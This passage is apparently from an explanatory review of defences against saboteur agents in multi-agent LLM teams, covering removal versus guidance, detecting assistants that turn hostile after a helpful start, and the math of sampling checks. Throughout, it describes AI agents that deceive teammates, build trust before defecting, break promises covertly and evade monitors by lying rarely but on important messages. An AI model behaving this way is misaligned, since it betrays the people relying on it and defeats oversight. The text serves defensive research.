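How the team treats a suspect matters more when many suspects may be innocent. Xie and colleagues tried both removing the suspect from the team and guiding it back to its task. To guide it, the system posed as the client and sent several messages reminding the suspect of its role and the team's goal.

Xie and colleagues tested both removal and guidance only against saboteurs that argued for inferior solutions. Removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, where it raised accuracy by around 10 points in several settings. In programming, removal lowered accuracy in all three structures, while guidance raised it by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents. A team may therefore do better with a saboteur that recommends clumsy solutions than with one fewer agent.

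Guidance also does less harm than removal if the suspect is innocent, since an honest agent loses only some time. Removing an innocent agent deprives the team of a good member and may leave the real saboteur in place. But guidance works only if the saboteur changes course, and one that wanted to stay on the team could agree and wait. Removal therefore makes more sense when the evidence is strong or the possible damage is severe, and guidance when the suspicion is weak.

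### Members that start out helpful

The saboteurs in Xie and colleagues' study followed one hidden strategy throughout. An attacker can also use a mixed strategy, earning trust with honest work before turning to sabotage. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested whether a language model could detect this change.

One study used records of 25 teams, each made up of three people and an AI assistant. Each team played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for the first 10 rounds and hostile for the last 15. It had learned to manage how much its teammates trusted it, so that it could mislead them at a useful moment.

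A language model acted as supervisor and saw the people's chat messages, the answers each member chose and how much the members trusted each other, but not the trivia questions. Musaffar and colleagues write in one passage that the records included the correct answers, but in another that the supervisor never saw them. Seeing the correct answers would have made the task much easier, because the supervisor could have counted the assistant's errors.

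The supervisor had to classify each stretch of play as helpful or hostile. Half the samples in the 10-round and 5-round tests were hostile, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Supervisor | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69% | 50% (without step-by-step reasoning) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, specially trained | – | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | – |

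The better models, both from 2025, could therefore recognise hostile conduct that no single message revealed. But none of the models without special training flagged anything when shown only one round at a time. Musaffar and colleagues call this a "benign bias" and link it to language models' tendency to be agreeable. In these cases the hostile member escaped because the supervisor treated everyone as helpful, not because a stricter check would have accused honest members.

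Training GPT-4.1 mini on 50 single-round examples removed this bias. The model then flagged every hostile round, but also 17.8% of the helpful ones. To reduce the false alarms, Musaffar and colleagues classed an assistant as hostile only after several flagged rounds. A threshold of three rounds worked best, with an accuracy of about 78%.

A count that never resets becomes less fair as the game goes on. If false alarms are independent, an honest assistant has a 26% chance of at least three false alarms in 10 rounds and an 85% chance in 25 rounds. A team that works together for months would eventually accuse almost every honest member. The team could avoid this by counting only recent rounds, or by comparing the number of flags with the number an honest member would normally receive.

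### How many messages to check

Suppose a team checks a random share q of all messages, and a check catches a false message with probability d. Each false message then has a probability of qd of being caught. If the checks are independent, the probability that k false messages all escape is

(1 − qd)^k.

The table gives the share of messages that the team has to check to keep this probability at 10%.

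| Chance that a check catches a false message | 1 false message | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 76% | 41% | 23% | 12% |
| 50% | not possible | not possible | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 20% | not possible | not possible | not possible | not possible | 54% |

Suppose a team checks messages at random and wants a 90% chance of catching at least one false message. If each check detects 90% of false messages, the team has to check 41% of its messages when the saboteur sends five false ones, and all of them when it sends only one. If each check detects only 20%, all five false messages escape 33% of the time even when the team checks everything. Random checks therefore work well against a saboteur that lies often, but badly against one that lies once and otherwise does honest work.

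The formula overstates how well checks protect a team, for two reasons. If all the false messages repeat the same plausible error, a check that misses one will probably miss the others, so checking them all is little better than checking one. Catching the fifth false message also does not undo the harm from the first four, so a team that catches one should go back over the sender's earlier work.

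A single lie can do serious harm only if it affects something important, so the team can concentrate its checks on the messages that do. Suppose the shop's team sends 100 messages, five of which authorise payments, and can make only 20 checks, each with a 90% chance of catching a false message. If it picks the 20 messages at random, it has an 18% chance of catching a false payment message. If it checks all five payment messages and picks the other 15 at random from the rest, that chance rises to 90%, while its chance of catching a false message among the rest falls only from 18% to 14%.

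More generally, a check is worth making if

p × d × loss > cost of the check,

where p is the probability that the message is false. Suppose one message in 1,000 is false and a check costs 5 cents. Checking an order for a $10,000 payment saves $9 on average. Checking a heading whose correction would cost $10 saves less than a cent. The builder should therefore check every message that could cause a large or irreversible loss and sample the rest. The sample is still necessary, because otherwise a saboteur could do a lot of damage through many small lies.

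Agents may not set these priorities on their own. Anand and Pappas (2026) tested teams of robots in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* and found that honest agents re-checked extreme reports about as often as ordinary ones.

### What staying hidden costs an attacker

A saboteur that has to pass as a cooperative agent must behave like one much of the time, which limits the damage it can do. Without a defence, Zhang and colleagues' open attack cut accuracy from 65% to 21%, while their covert attacks left it between 37% and 40%. G-Safeguard helped far more against the open attack, but because the covert attacks did less damage to begin with, teams using the defence did about as well against the open attack as against two of the three covert ones.

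Xie and colleagues similarly describe a trade-off between subtlety and disruption. On the general-knowledge set used to test the detector, arguing for inferior solutions lowered team scores by 12.7 points on average and was the easiest sabotage to detect, while delay lowered them by 0.3 points and was the hardest. The trade-off is less clear across all six sets, where invented facts lowered scores the most, by 13.4 points, compared with 8.8 for inferior solutions. Xie and colleagues did not run the detector on the other sets, so a saboteur that invents facts could do a lot of harm there without being detected.

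Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, found a similar pattern in a game in which four agents share a stock of fish. With GPT-4.1 mini, cooperative teams preserved the stock for all 12 rounds. When one agent was openly greedy, the stock collapsed almost at once. It lasted longer when that agent promised to cooperate but secretly planned to break its promises. The deceptive agent therefore had more time to fish, and ended with a moderate catch. In the 2026 version, Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested defences based on language models. These detected some kinds of uncooperative behaviour, but others "remain largely undetectable".

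A hidden attack can do more total damage than an open one if it lasts longer. An open attack that lowers accuracy by 44 points on each of two jobs does less damage overall than a hidden one that lowers it by 9 points on each of 20 jobs. Forcing a saboteur to hide therefore protects the team less the longer the saboteur can stay.

Some hidden saboteurs achieve very little, as the persuasion-only attack in *TAMAS* showed. In a small informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, Osimi and Khoriaty had teams of GPT-4o mini agents answer school science questions. Some of the agents were saboteurs that argued for wrong answers while pretending to help. As long as honest agents outnumbered the saboteurs, accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points.

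The questions were easy enough that a single honest agent answered 90% correctly, so the honest agents rarely needed a teammate's advice. The saboteurs were also simple. Invented facts did much more damage in Xie and colleagues' harder tasks, and persuasive adversaries did more damage in the 2024 debates among three agents. A covert saboteur probably has the most influence when its teammates cannot easily check what it tells them.

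### Open, covert and mixed attacks under one defence

No published study appears to have tested a defence against open, covert and mixed attacks with the same models and tasks, which is necessary to find out whether it stops open attacks but misses the others. Zhang et al. and Xie et al. compared open with covert attacks, and in both studies the detectors did worse against most or all of the covert ones. For single agents, *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that checking each action against the user's task greatly reduced attacks, but that the covert attack remained the most likely to succeed without the user noticing.

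Evidence on mixed strategies comes from separate experiments. Musaffar and colleagues studied an assistant that turned hostile after a helpful start, but did not compare it with one that was hostile throughout. DynaTrust's sleeper agents also began with honest work, but their attacks were based on openly harmful requests.

A defence's results against open attacks and against covert attacks cannot simply be combined to predict how it will handle a mixture of the two. If a saboteur makes one open move, the team may remove it before its covert moves do any harm. But if the saboteur has built up enough trust, the team may dismiss the open move as a mistake and not investigate further.
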